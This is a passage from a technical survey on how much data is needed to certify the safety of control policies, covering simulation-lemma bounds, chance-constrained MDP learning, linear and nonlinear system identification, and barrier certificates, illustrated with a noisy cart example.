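Lobel and Parr use a two-state system to show that no better bound in terms of η exists. In the real system the first state always leads back to itself, while in the model it leads to the second with probability η at each step. If the second state is unsafe, q is 0 and q̂ is exactly 1 − (1 − η)^H. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how the model is trained, since the gap cannot be bounded more tightly. This conclusion holds only when the error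 in each step is measured in total variation.

### Adding up relative entropy

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which set the minimum number of rollouts for a test, is also known as relative entropy. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. If the relative entropy between the fitted and the true distribution is at most κ for every state-action pair, it is therefore at most Hκ for trajectories of H steps. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of half the relative entropy, then gives

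|q̂ − q| ≤ √(Hκ/2).

With n samples per state-action pair, κ is about 1/n up to logarithmic factors, so the number of samples needed per pair falls from H²/Δ² to about H/Δ². For a horizon H of 100 steps and a margin Δ of one percentage point, this reduces the requirement from about 100 million samples per pair to about 1 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Measure of the error in one step | Error in q after H steps | Largest error allowed per step | Samples per state-action pair, without constants and logarithms |
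|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, η | Hη | 0.0001 | 100 million |
| Relative entropy, κ | √(Hκ/2) | 0.000002 | 1 million |

The saving is a factor of H because the errors that add up fastest are also the easiest to detect. An error can add to the chance of failure at each of 100 steps only if the run lasts through most of them, so the chance of failure per step must be small, say 1%. The observed frequency of a rare event varies little from sample to sample. Estimating a probability of 1% to within 0.0001 takes about 0.01/0.0001², or one million samples, whereas a probability near one half would take 25 times as many.

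### One dataset for every policy

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) builds a complete method on this argument. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a system with states, actions and random transitions, and a chance constraint limits the probability of a bad trajectory. Here, each step has a known cost between 0 and 1, and a cost t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A trajectory is bad if its total weighted cost exceeds a budget. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

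Whether a trajectory ends up over budget depends on what it has already spent, so they add the remaining budget b to the state. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability of a violation from state s at step h. It obeys the recursion

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b′, h + 1),

where a is the action the policy takes, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and b′ is the budget left after paying for the action. At the end, q is 1 if the budget is overspent and 0 otherwise. To keep the table finite, they cut off the distant future and round the budget down and the costs up. Every trajectory that breaks the real constraint also breaks the rounded one, so the rounding can only make the verdict stricter.

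P is unknown, so the learner draws n next states for each state-action pair and records the frequencies P̂. Around each P̂ it places a confidence set, which contains all distributions p with

KL(P̂ ‖ p) ≤ κₙ, where κₙ = [(d − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(|S||A|/β)]/n.

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and d is a known limit on how many states can follow any one state-action pair. Because P̂ is the first argument, the set can include distributions that give some probability to a next state that did not appear in the sample.

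The verifier then runs the recursion backwards and at each step uses whichever distribution in the set gives the highest violation probability. If every set contains the true distribution, the result is an upper bound on q.

The condition that every set contains the true distribution involves |S||A| distributions and does not depend on the policy. When it holds, the upper bound is valid for all policies at once, including one chosen by an optimiser using the same data, so no correction for the number of candidate policies is needed. With 100 states and 5 actions, the condition covers 500 sets, while there are 5¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁷⁰) ways to assign one action to each state.

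The relative-entropy argument also applies to the worst-case model, so even when the worst case is taken at every step, the upper bound exceeds the true rounded violation probability by at most 2r, where r = √(Hκₙ/2).

Lu and Yi use this to find a policy that is safe and also earns a high return. They prove that, up to constants and logarithms,

|S||A| · [(1 − γ)⁻³ε⁻² + (1 − γ)⁻¹ρ⁻²]

transitions are enough. With probability at least 1 − β the returned policy then meets the original constraint, and its return is within ε (plus any shortfall of the optimiser) of the best policy that clears the safety limit by a margin ρ. The term with ε pays for estimating returns and the term with ρ pays for safety. The latter is the H/Δ² rule again, once for each state-action pair. An earlier bound by the same two researchers and a colleague grew with |S|² and with (1 − γ)⁻⁴ in both terms.

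They also prove a lower bound of the same form. For the safety term, they construct a system in which each decision state has one hidden safe action, and every other action raises the per-step chance of failure by an amount proportional to ρ/H. A policy is safe only if it picks the safe action in nearly every decision state, so the learner must identify that action in at least 31 of every 32 states. Each sample contributes relative entropy of order ρ²/H toward identifying the safe action, and each state has |A| actions to search.

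This lower bound applies to finding a safe policy. Checking a given policy with rollouts takes far fewer samples. The systems used in the proof also have violation probabilities around 22%, where outcomes vary a lot between runs. With a limit of 1%, failures are rare and outcomes vary less, so fewer samples may well be enough, but the proof doesn't establish whether they are.

### The assumptions, and a case with 100 states

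Three conditions do much of the work in the upper bound, besides the ability to request a transition from any state and action.

The number of possible successors, d, must be small and known. κₙ is almost proportional to d, so if any state can follow any other, the bound grows by another factor of about |S|. A board game or an inventory system may have few successors per state, but a noisy machine whose position is divided into cells often has many. With σ = 0.10 and cells 0.01 wide, the cart's next position spreads over about 80 cells within four standard deviations of its mean, and Gaussian noise gives every cell some probability.

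The method also requires a planner that can solve the constrained optimisation. Lu and Yi prove that solving it exactly is NP-hard, even when the transitions are known and deterministic, because the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit) is a special case. Verifying a fixed policy avoids this difficulty because the recursion requires no search over policies.

Finally, the guarantee on returns is relative to policies that have margin ρ under the rounded test. If no such policy exists, the algorithm may return "unresolved". A policy whose total cost often lands just under the budget can fail the rounded test even if the transitions are known perfectly. The user must also choose ρ beforehand, as with the indifference region in a sequential test.

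With 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, the safety term is 500 × 100 × 10,000, or 500 million transitions. If the return should be within 0.5 of the best, on a scale with a maximum of 100, the other term is 2 billion transitions.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are large. The proof requires r to be at most ρ/8. With three successors per pair, β = 5%, and the discounted future cut off after 1,407 steps, as in the theorem, meeting this condition takes about 26 billion samples per pair, or 13 trillion in all.

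A team needs less data if it only wants to certify policies over 100 steps and wants every policy with a margin of at least one percentage point to pass. In that case, r can be as large as ρ/2, and 92 million samples per pair are enough, or 46 billion in total. With 100 possible successors instead of three, the same goal takes 48 times as many samples.

Testing one fixed policy takes much less data than learning a model. Lu and Yi's second algorithm trains a policy without a model, then tests it on 2 ln(2/β)/ρ² fresh trajectories for one constraint. That is about 74,000 runs here, or 7.4 million transitions at 100 steps each. Learning the model takes some 6,000 times as much data because its guarantee covers all policies and all the states they might visit. The model is worth the extra data when a team will keep changing the policy, or when knowledge of the physics reduces the number of things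 to estimate.

In experiments, the method needed far less data than the proof's worst-case formula requires. One test set a violation limit of 13% and ρ = 0.0035 on a chain of eight decision states, each with a safe and a risky action. For this test, the formula requires about 30 billion samples per state-action pair. The algorithm returned no policy with 1,000 samples per pair, but it returned one in 30 of 150 trials with 2,000 and in all 150 with 5,000. Every returned policy was safe.

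This is partly because the problem has easy solutions, since always taking the safe action leads to a violation less than 2% of the time. Finding policies close to the limit took more samples. With 8 million samples per pair, the average return came within 0.1% of that of the best safe policy in the class. On a simulated power grid with a battery, 5,000 samples per pair were enough to select the best safe policy in all 60 trials.

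### Continuous states and the Lipschitz constant

For a machine with continuous states, a model usually predicts the next state to within some distance e. What such an error does depends on whether the closed loop amplifies or damps it. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, so that two nearby states are at most L times as far apart after one step under the same noise. An error already present grows by at most a factor L, and the model adds up to e again. After H steps, the predicted and the real state differ by at most

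e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) showed that the Lipschitz constant L is central to multi-step prediction. Over 50 steps, the sum 1 + L + … + L⁴⁹ is about 1,160 for L = 1.1, exactly 50 for L = 1, and just under 10 for L = 0.9. When L is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − L), however long the horizon. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this kind of damping to derive bounds on expected return.

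For the final prediction to be accurate to 0.01, the error at each step can be at most about 0.001 when L = 0.9, but only 0.0000086 when L = 1.1. If the fitted model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, L = 1.1 requires about 14,000 times as much data as L = 0.9.

To turn a distance into a probability, the verifier can shrink the safe set by the largest possible deviation and compute how often the model leaves the smaller set. If the model stays inside the smaller set, the real machine stays inside the original one. This raises the estimated probability of failure by the probability that a run of the model comes within that distance of the original boundary without crossing it.

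The policy also affects L. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) bounds the closed-loop constant by L_f(1 + L_π), where L_f is the constant of the dynamics and L_π that of the policy. A steep neural network policy therefore makes the bound worse. Such products can also be very pessimistic because they ignore direction. The cart has a constant of 1 without control, and its policy has a constant of 0.1. Adding the two gives 1.1, but the policy's correction opposes the offset, so the true constant is 0.9. Over 50 steps, a constant of 1.1 multiplies the one-step error by about 1,160, while 0.9 multiplies it by about 10.

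Process noise offers another way to bound the error, which needs no Lipschitz constant. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, study systems with Gaussian process noise whose dynamics may even have jumps. They compare the true and the predicted distribution of the next state, which are two Gaussians with slightly different centres. If the centres are e apart, the relative entropy is e²/(2σ²), and the argument from the finite case gives an error in q of at most

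e√H/(2σ).

This bound grows with √H even if the closed loop is unstable. With e = 0.001, σ = 0.10 and H = 50 steps, the error in q is at most 3.5 percentage points. For the same e and H, the Lipschitz bound with L = 1.1 allows a state error of up to 1.16, which is more than the distance from the centre of the cart's safe set to its edge.

The bound is useful, however, only if noise affects every coordinate the model can get wrong. In many machines, random forces act on the speed, and the position changes only through the speed. If the model mispredicts a coordinate without noise, the predicted and true distributions do not overlap, so the bound gives no useful limit on the error in the safety estimate.

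### The precision the cart needs

The running example is simple enough to calculate the tolerated error directly. Suppose the verifier knows that the closed loop has the form x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t) but has to estimate a, whose true value is 0.9, and σ, whose true value is 0.12. Starting from 0.8, the cart leaves the safe set with probability

q ≈ 1 − Φ((1 − 0.8a)/σ).

This probability reaches the 1% limit when (1 − 0.8a)/σ falls to 2.326. With σ fixed at 0.12, that happens at a = 0.9010, so an error of about 0.001 in the coefficient is enough to reach the limit. With a fixed at 0.9, it happens at σ = 0.1204, the value found earlier, so an error of about 0.0004 in the standard deviation is enough.

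If both a and σ are uncertain, their errors share the margin of 0.018 percentage points. Near the true values, an error in a changes q by about 0.17 times its size, and an error in σ by about 0.51 times its size. An error of 0.0005 in a therefore uses almost half of the margin and leaves room for an error of only about 0.0002 in σ. The confidence interval must be narrower by about another factor of two, because the estimate may already be off in the unfavourable direction before the verifier adds its allowance.

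At σ = 0.10, the tolerances are 0.059 for the coefficient and 0.020 for the standard deviation, both nearly 57 times as wide.

The general argument based on total variation is much stricter and would allow an error of only about 0.00007 in the coefficient at σ = 0.12, because it bounds the error in the probability of every event. Verification only requires the probability of one event, far out in the tail, where a small shift of the distribution changes that probability by only a small amount. Using the formula for this event loosens the required precision by a factor of 15, which reduces the data needed by a factor of about 230. But this relies on the noise being Gaussian.

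Damping limits how much the error accumulates over a longer horizon. Inside the safe set, an error of 0.001 in the coefficient adds at most 0.001 to the prediction error at each step. Because L is 0.9, the total prediction error from this source is at most 0.01.

### Accurate on average, but missing a rare mode

All these bounds assume that the model is accurate everywhere, or at least wherever the policy goes. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma in which the error per step is averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. So average accuracy can be enough, provided the average is taken over those states and actions. Test data often come from some other policy, so a model can have very low test error and still be inaccurate for the policy being verified.

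Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, measured how this happens with code world models, which are simulators that a large language model writes as ordinary programs for a planner to search through. The usual acceptance test checks whether the program reproduces a sample of recorded transitions.

One of the test systems, different from the running example, was a cart on a track with a wall. A small reward lay on one side and a large one behind the wall. The recorded runs used random actions, and only 1.14% of such runs touched the wall, so the chance that 40 independent runs all miss it is 63%. If the program is then tested on 40 more runs, the chance that all 80 miss the wall is still 40%.

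In the experiment, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the programs from a description that didn't mention the wall. In 20 of 40 independent sets of runs, the cart never touched the wall. Each of those 20 sets led to a program that passed the test but had no wall in it. Using that program, the planner drove the cart into the real wall, where it stayed pinned for the rest of the episode. With a hand-written model that lacked the wall, the planner's return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 with the true dynamics.

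When the data contained a contact, the language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts on this cart and a pendulum with a hard stop. With circular or square patches in a plane, they never recovered the region in 156 attempts. A better model might, but no model can recover a mode from data in which it never occurs, because a program with the wall and one without it fit such data equally well. Choosing the right one requires prior knowledge or information from the specification.

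Making the test stricter did not help either. Aguilar Martín varied its tolerance from a billionth to 0.3, and the chance of catching the missing wall stayed the same. The program without a wall makes no errors until the cart reaches the wall, after which it is completely wrong, so there is no small error for a stricter test to detect. A model with 3% too much drag passed the test 99.7% of the time and did not harm the planner.

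A limit on the Lipschitz constant would rule out errors this sharp. If the true dynamics and the model both have Lipschitz constant L and differ by an amount e at one point, they must differ by more than e/2 everywhere within a distance e/(4L) of it, so random tests can detect the error without hitting that exact point. This limit doesn't hold at a wall, which stops the cart instantly, so the dynamics there have no finite constant. Even for smooth dynamics, the limit gave little protection. Aguilar Martín calculated the region where the 40 runs could exclude an error as large as the wall's for constants up to 5.77, and it contained only 1.9% of the points that the misled planner looked up in its model.

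A safety certificate should use the mode's frequency under the policy to be deployed. The system hit the wall in about one in ninety runs with random actions, but in every episode with the planner. A few runs with the planner in control would have exposed the error.

If a mode missing from the model occurs in a fraction r of the deployed policy's runs, it can raise the true violation probability by up to r. To show at 95% confidence that all such modes together occur in less than a fraction Δ of runs, the verifier needs about 3/Δ runs of that policy, all consistent with the model. For the cart, that is about 400 runs at σ = 0.10 and about 16,000 at σ = 0.12. These numbers double if half the margin has to cover errors in a and σ. Even 32,000 runs is only about a hundredth of the number needed when counting exits at σ = 0.12.

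## How much data it takes to learn the dynamics to a given precision

At σ = 0.12, an error of about 0.001 in the cart's coefficient uses up the whole margin. The number of transitions needed to reach that precision depends mainly on prior knowledge of the dynamics. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data if the dynamics are known to be linear, but can take thousands or even millions of times the data if they are known only to be smooth.

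### Least squares and excitation

A linear system follows the equation

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

where u(t) is the action and the matrices A and B hold the unknown coefficients. The usual way to estimate them is least squares, which picks the matrices whose predictions have the smallest total squared error on the recorded transitions.

Under its policy, the cart has a single coefficient a, and the least-squares estimate is â = Σ x(t)x(t+1) / Σ x(t)². Substituting x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t) gives the error

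â − a = Σ x(t)w(t) / Σ x(t)².

The pushes w(t) have both signs and partly cancel, so the numerator is typically about σ√(Σ x(t)²). If the T recorded states have root-mean-square size m, the error is therefore about σ/(m√T). A cart that always sits at 0 gives no information about a, because every coefficient predicts the same next position. Excitation is control engineers' term for how strongly the state moves in the data.

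With several states and actions, the data may move some directions strongly and others hardly at all. Let z(t) be the list of all d state and action values at step t. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of z(t)z(t)ᵀ, which is the mean squared size of the data along the direction they move least. With probability at least 1 − β, the error in the estimated matrices is then at most

Cσ √((d + ln(1/β)) / (T·λ_min)).

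C is a constant that does not depend on the system, and the error is the most that the prediction for a z of length 1 can change when the estimated coefficients replace the true ones. Jedra and Proutiere (2020), in *Finite-time Identification of Stable Linear Systems*, proved a bound of this form for stable systems driven only by noise. Tsiamis and colleagues give nearly the same bound for systems with random inputs, with a slightly larger logarithmic factor.

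The amount of data needed grows with the dimension d because each row of A and B together has d unknown coefficients, and each transition supplies one equation per row. Doubling the number of states and actions therefore about doubles the data needed, provided the excitation stays the same.

The bound holds only after a minimum number of steps, called the burn-in time. In Jedra and Proutiere's bound, the burn-in time depends on the sum of the sizes of all powers of A, which measures how long a push keeps affecting the system. For the cart, the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The burn-in matters only if the verifier tolerates an error above about 0.1, which is a hundred times the error that matters at σ = 0.12.

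To verify a policy other than the one that produced the data, the verifier must also separate the effect of the state from that of the action. The cart's action is always −0.1 times its offset, so the data determine only the combined coefficient, 0.9, which is enough to verify the current policy. To verify a policy that corrects 30% of the offset, the verifier also needs to know how strongly the cart responds to an action, which it can learn only if somebody adds random variation to the actions. If that variation is a tenth the size of the process noise, learning the new closed loop's coefficient takes about 22 times as much data as learning the old one's to the same precision.

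Carefully chosen inputs can provide more excitation than random ones. *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2020) chooses periodic inputs that maximize the smallest eigenvalue within a limit on input energy. The best inputs depend on the unknown matrix A, so the algorithm alternates between estimating A and redesigning the inputs, and each round is three times as long as the last. In one family of systems with d slowly decaying states, learning A takes fewer samples with the designed inputs than with the best random noise, by a factor of order d, because the effects of slow, steady inputs add up while those of random inputs partly cancel.

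The amount of data needed also depends on how the inputs are limited. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Robust Control from Coarse-Grained Identification* (Tu, Boczar and colleagues, 2017) estimates how a system's output responds over the r steps after a single push. If each experiment has a fixed energy budget, the required number of time steps grows as r². If the limit applies only to the size of the input at each step, the number grows as r, because the tester can keep pushing throughout the experiment. For a response lasting 50 steps, this is a fiftyfold difference. The paper proves that neither rate can be improved by more than a constant factor.

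### The minimum for any method

Jedra and Proutiere (2019), in *Sample Complexity Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification*, show that every estimation method needs a minimum amount of excitation, using the same argument that gave the minimum number of rollouts. A method that estimates A to within ε must distinguish A from another matrix A′ at distance 2ε. From a state x, the next state is Gaussian under either matrix, and the two means are |(A − A′)x| apart, so one transition contributes a relative entropy of |(A − A′)x|²/(2σ²).

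These contributions add up along the trajectory. The hardest A′ to rule out differs from A only in the direction that the trajectory excites least. Let Λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the state covariances summed over all steps, which is about T·λ_min. For this A′, the total relative entropy is 2ε²Λ/σ². Telling the two matrices apart with error probability β takes at least ln(1/(2.4β)), so

Λ ≥ σ² ln(1/(2.4β)) / (2ε²).

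This has the same form as the least-squares bound, except that it lacks the dimension. Tsiamis and colleagues report a later version that includes it, so least squares is close to the best possible method.

The inequality holds for every linear system, stable or not, but only for methods that are also accurate for systems close to A.

In normal running, the cart's offset has variance σ²/(1 − 0.9²), so Λ is about 5.3σ²T. The inequality then implies that any method needs at least 201,000 steps to estimate a to within 0.001 at 95% confidence. Least squares needs about 730,000, less than four times as many.

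### Dependent samples from one trajectory

The standard theory of regression does not apply directly to samples from one long run, because they depend on one another. One remedy is to make many short runs and use only the last transition of each. With runs of 100 steps, this discards 99% of the data.

Newer proofs keep all the data. Tsiamis and colleagues explain that these proofs rely on the push w(t) being independent of everything that happened up to x(t). Each term x(t)w(t) in the error therefore has mean zero given the past, however strongly the states depend on one another. The sum of these terms is called a martingale, and the proofs bound it relative to √(Σ x(t)²). A large state increases both quantities, so their ratio stays manageable even if the states grow.

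The proofs also need a lower bound on the excitation, which comes from a "small-ball" condition. Whatever has happened so far, the coming states must have at least a fixed probability of lying some minimum distance from zero in any given direction. Fresh noise guarantees this if it reaches every state, even if the system has not settled into a steady state.

Dependence between samples has little effect on the estimation error. Tsiamis and colleagues simulated systems with 25 states and compared the error from dependent samples with the error from independent samples of the same distribution. The ratio of the two errors stayed around 1, even for systems with a long memory.

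A long memory can even help, because the effects of past pushes accumulate and the state moves further. For a cart running under its own noise, the standard deviation of â is √((1 − a²)/T). The noise level σ cancels because larger pushes also produce larger states. For the same precision, a cart with a = 0.99 needs about 1/46 as much data as one with a = 0.3.

If the system is unstable and its state grows exponentially, the estimation error usually shrinks exponentially. But *Near optimal finite time identification of arbitrary linear dynamical systems* (2018) shows that least squares can fail to converge to the true dynamics of such a system, even when the state is much larger than the noise. This can happen when two directions grow at exactly the same rate, because the state then settles onto a single line and the data contain little information about the direction across it.

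Dependence between the pushes is a more serious problem than dependence between the states. If gusts last longer than one step, w(t) is correlated with x(t), and the terms x(t)w(t) no longer have mean zero. For the cart, a correlation of 0.01 between successive pushes shifts the least-squares estimate by about 0.002. This shift is twice the error that uses up the margin at σ = 0.12, and collecting more data does not remove it. Tsiamis and colleagues call the theory fragile in this respect because it essentially assumes that the true system belongs to the model class.

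The bounds above describe how the data requirement grows, but a verifier can't use them directly as certificates because their constants are typically large and λ_min depends on the unknown system. A certificate needs a confidence region computed from the recorded data, which the martingale argument provides. The region is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions the data excite strongly and wide in the others. Computing it requires only the data and an upper limit on the noise level. With a single unknown coefficient and a well-chosen setting, this method takes about 2.4 times as much data as the usual normal approximation for the same precision at 95% confidence.

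### Systems with weakly excited directions

Noise or actions often reach some states only through others. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, give an example with three states, where only the first and third receive noise directly. The third state drives the second with strength b, and the second drives the first with strength α. The second state is about b times the size of the noise, so the error in α after T samples is about 1/(b√T). Reducing b from 1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the number of samples needed for a given precision by 10,000. If b can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of samples is enough for all such systems.

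They then exclude such nearly disconnected systems by requiring a minimum distance from any system in which the noise fails to reach some state. Even so, the worst case among systems with n states requires at least

4^(n−3) ln(1/β) / (3ε²)

samples with any method. The hard cases are chains in which each state passes less than half of its signal to the next. The variance of the signal falls roughly fourfold at each link, so each additional state multiplies the requirement by four. Going from 10 to 20 states multiplies it by about a million. Someone who controls the inputs can avoid this by pushing harder, but the input energy then has to grow exponentially instead.

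Adding actuators shortens the chains. The controllability index is the number of steps that noise and inputs need to reach every state, and Tsiamis and Pappas prove that the amount of data needed grows at most exponentially with this index. In their simulations, the number of samples needed appeared to grow exponentially with the length of a chain that had one input at the end, but much more slowly when there were inputs at every second state.

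These results are about recovering the coefficients, but a verifier may not need all of them. In the example with three states, a weak link makes α hard to estimate, but it also keeps the second state small. The error in α is about 1/(b√T) and the state it multiplies is about bσ, so the resulting prediction error is about σ/√T for any b. A verifier that checks one policy on data from that policy can therefore tolerate a poor estimate of α.

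The poor estimate becomes dangerous when another policy or an unusual starting state moves the second state much further than the data did. A guarantee for many policies at once has to cover this case. Designing a policy can be just as hard. Tsiamis, Ziemann, Morari and colleagues prove in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) that learning to stabilise a system with fewer inputs than states can take exponentially many samples, and that learning to control such a system well can be exponentially hard.

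### Nonlinear dynamics

For some nonlinear systems, engineers know the equations and lack only the coefficients. The system then has the form

x(t+1) = Θ φ(x(t), u(t)) + w(t),

where φ is a list of known functions, called features, and Θ is a matrix of unknown coefficients. A pendulum with unknown mass and length has this form, and its features are the angle, the angular speed, the sine of the angle and the applied torque. The equation is linear in Θ, so least squares works as before, with φ in place of the state and action.

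Excitation is less certain than in linear systems, however, because a feature can be zero throughout the region that the data cover. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* that this can't happen if the features are real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them near every point, as it does for polynomials, sines and exponentials. Unless a combination of such functions is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of volume zero. Noise with a continuous component therefore keeps exciting every combination of features, and random inputs are enough to make the error shrink as 1/√T.

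This guarantee does not extend to all smooth functions. A function can have infinitely many derivatives and still be zero over an interval, and Musavi and colleagues give counterexamples of this kind. The wall in Aguilar Martín's experiment is a simple case. If the noise is bounded and never takes the cart as far as the wall, even an infinitely long run gives no data about it.

The theorem also covers data collected under a stabilising policy with added random variation, but the policy must be real-analytic too. Neural networks with smooth GELU units meet this condition, but those with the common piecewise-linear ReLU units do not. The theorem gives no formula for the constant in front of 1/√T. A very steep analytic function behaves almost like a discontinuous jump, so even if the error shrinks at the 1/√T rate, reaching a given precision can take far more samples than it is possible to collect.

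If the equations are unknown, the verifier may be able to assume only that the next state depends smoothly on the current one. Suppose the dynamics are Lipschitz and the tolerated error is e. The verifier can divide the state space into boxes with sides of about e, within which the dynamics are nearly constant. With d state variables (the policy fixes the actions), there are about (1/e)^d boxes, and averaging away the noise in each takes about 1/e² samples, so the total is about (1/e)^(d+2) samples.

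The boxes can be larger when the function is smoother, because a polynomial can approximate the function within each box. With s bounded derivatives, the total number of samples needed is about (1/e)^(2+d/s), so the error after T samples shrinks as T^(−s/(2s+d)). Ziemann, Sandberg and Matni (2022), in *Single Trajectory Nonparametric Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics*, prove that least squares achieves this rate on a single trajectory of a stable system if s is greater than d/2. No method can achieve a better rate, even with independent samples.

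The table gives the approximate number of samples for an error of 0.01 at the best possible rate, without constants and logarithms.

| Number of states | Linear dynamics | Two bounded derivatives | Lipschitz only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 30,000 | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 6 | 60,000 | 10 billion | 10 quadrillion |

Even more data may be needed when s is d/2 or less. For such functions, *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (Wang and Tyagi, 2026) gives a bound for least squares whose data-dependent part shrinks only as T^(−s/(2d)). At this rate, Lipschitz dynamics with three states would take about a trillion samples instead of 10 billion. Wang and Tyagi conjecture that the slowdown is real and not a weakness of their proof. A drone has twelve states, counting position, orientation, and linear and angular velocity,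 so the faster rate would require its dynamics to have more than six bounded derivatives.

In linear systems, a long memory can reduce the amount of data needed, but Ziemann and colleagues' bound for nonlinear systems requires more data as the closed loop's Lipschitz constant L approaches 1. For Lipschitz dynamics with one state variable, the memory-dependent part of the requirement grows as 1/(1 − L)², so moving from L = 0.9 to L = 0.99 multiplies it by 100. Ziemann and colleagues leave open for which nonlinear systems this dependence is unavoidable.

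Many machines also switch between modes, as a car does when it moves from dry road to ice. Wang and Tyagi study systems in which the mode changes at random and the data record which mode was active. The effective sample size for a mode is the run length T times the probability of that mode. If ice accounts for 1% of the steps, learning the dynamics on ice takes a run about 100 times as long as if every step were on ice.

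### Counting transitions for the cart

At σ = 0.12, the verifier has to show that the distance from the cart's expected next position to the edge, measured in standard deviations, is at least 2.3263. This distance is

k = (1 − 0.8a)/σ,

and its true value is 2.3333, so the verifier has to resolve a difference of 0.0070.

The estimate of a has a standard deviation of σ/(m√T), which contributes 0.8/(m√T) to the uncertainty in k. The estimate of σ has a standard deviation of σ/√(2T), which contributes k/√(2T). The two errors are independent, so the standard deviation of the estimated k is

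√((0.64/m² + k²/2)/T).

For a 5% chance of error on each side, the difference of 0.0070 must be 3.29 of these standard deviations. If the recorded states have a root-mean-square size of m = 0.5, this takes T ≈ 1.17 million transitions. The coefficient and the noise level each account for about half the uncertainty. At σ = 0.10, the same calculation gives about 280 transitions, compared with 1,182 rollouts.

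The requirement at σ = 0.12 depends on what the verifier records and what it assumes.

| Data | Assumptions about the cart | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts from 0.8, recorded only as safe or unsafe | None about its motion | 3.1 million |
| Steps of one long run in normal operation | Linear, Gaussian noise | 2.5 million |
| Transitions from states of typical size 0.5 | Linear, Gaussian noise | 1.2 million |
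| Transitions from 0.8 | Gaussian noise | 0.83 million |
| Transitions from any states, a known | Linear, Gaussian noise | 0.60 million |

Transitions from 0.8 come from the same experiment as the rollouts, but the verifier records the final position instead of a label. This reduces the data needed by almost a factor of four, and it doesn't require the dynamics to be linear because every transition starts at 0.8. One long run is much less efficient because the cart spends most of its time near the centre. Its offset has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the verifier has to extrapolate from small offsets to 0.8.

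Assuming linearity becomes useful when the verifier can't choose the starting states. Suppose the states are spread evenly between −1 and 1, σ is known, and the verifier assumes only a Lipschitz constant of 1 rather than linearity. It can use only transitions that start within about 0.0003 of 0.8, because the expected next position might differ too much from further away. In the worst case it needs about 1.8 billion transitions.

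Knowing the form of the model saves much more data when the safety limit is strict. If the limit is one failure in a million rollouts and the policy fails about a quarter that often, certifying it from rollouts alone takes about 11.8 million rollouts. If the dynamics are known to be linear with Gaussian noise, and states have a typical size of 0.5, about 2,200 transitions are enough. The verifier can infer how often rare failures occur from ordinary disturbances, without waiting for failures to happen.

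That inference is wrong if the noise is not Gaussian. Suppose 95% of the pushes have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the other 5% have a standard deviation of 0.30. The overall standard deviation is 0.118, and the formula gives a violation probability of 0.90%. The true value is 1.12%, so the policy is unsafe. With 100,000 transitions, the verifier would certify it more than 99% of the time. More data would make the false certificate more likely.

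Checking the noise distribution would reveal the problem in this case. Among 100,000 pushes, about 570 would exceed four standard deviations, while a Gaussian distribution would produce about six. When the limit is one in a million, such a check is much less likely to reveal a problem. A gust that occurs once in 100,000 steps and always throws the cart off the line would make the violation probability at least ten times the limit, but a sample of 2,200 transitions would have a 98% chance of containing no such gust.

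## Barrier certificates computed from samples

A barrier certificate bounds the violation probability using conditions on single steps, whereas counting rollouts and fitting a model both estimate how whole runs end. The verifier looks for a function of the state that is small where runs begin and large where the system is unsafe, and whose expected value increases by at most a small amount at each step. If such a function exists, few runs can reach the large values found in unsafe states.

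### The conditions and the bound

A function B that is never negative is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions, for some λ > 1 and c ≥ 0:

- B(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state,
- B(x) ≥ λ at every unsafe state,
- E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ B(x) + c at every state x.

To derive the bound, suppose that each run stops as soon as it enters the unsafe set. B starts at 1 or less and its expected value rises by at most c per step, so after H steps the expected value is at most 1 + cH. Runs that stopped in the unsafe set have a value of at least λ, and no run has a negative value, so the expected value is also at least λq. Hence

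q ≤ (1 + cH)/λ.

For the cart at σ = 0.10, a simple choice is B(x) = x²/0.64, which equals 1 at the starting position of 0.8 and 1.5625 at the edge of the safe set. After one step from x, the expected value of B is (0.81x² + σ²)/0.64, so c = σ²/0.64, or about 0.016. The resulting bound on q is 65%, while the true value is 0.26%. Steeper functions give much tighter bounds, but even the best possible function gives about 0.7%.

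### Searching without a model

The third condition involves the dynamics and the noise. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) assumes that both are unknown and replaces them with samples. It takes B to be a polynomial with Q coefficients and searches for those coefficients along with λ and c.

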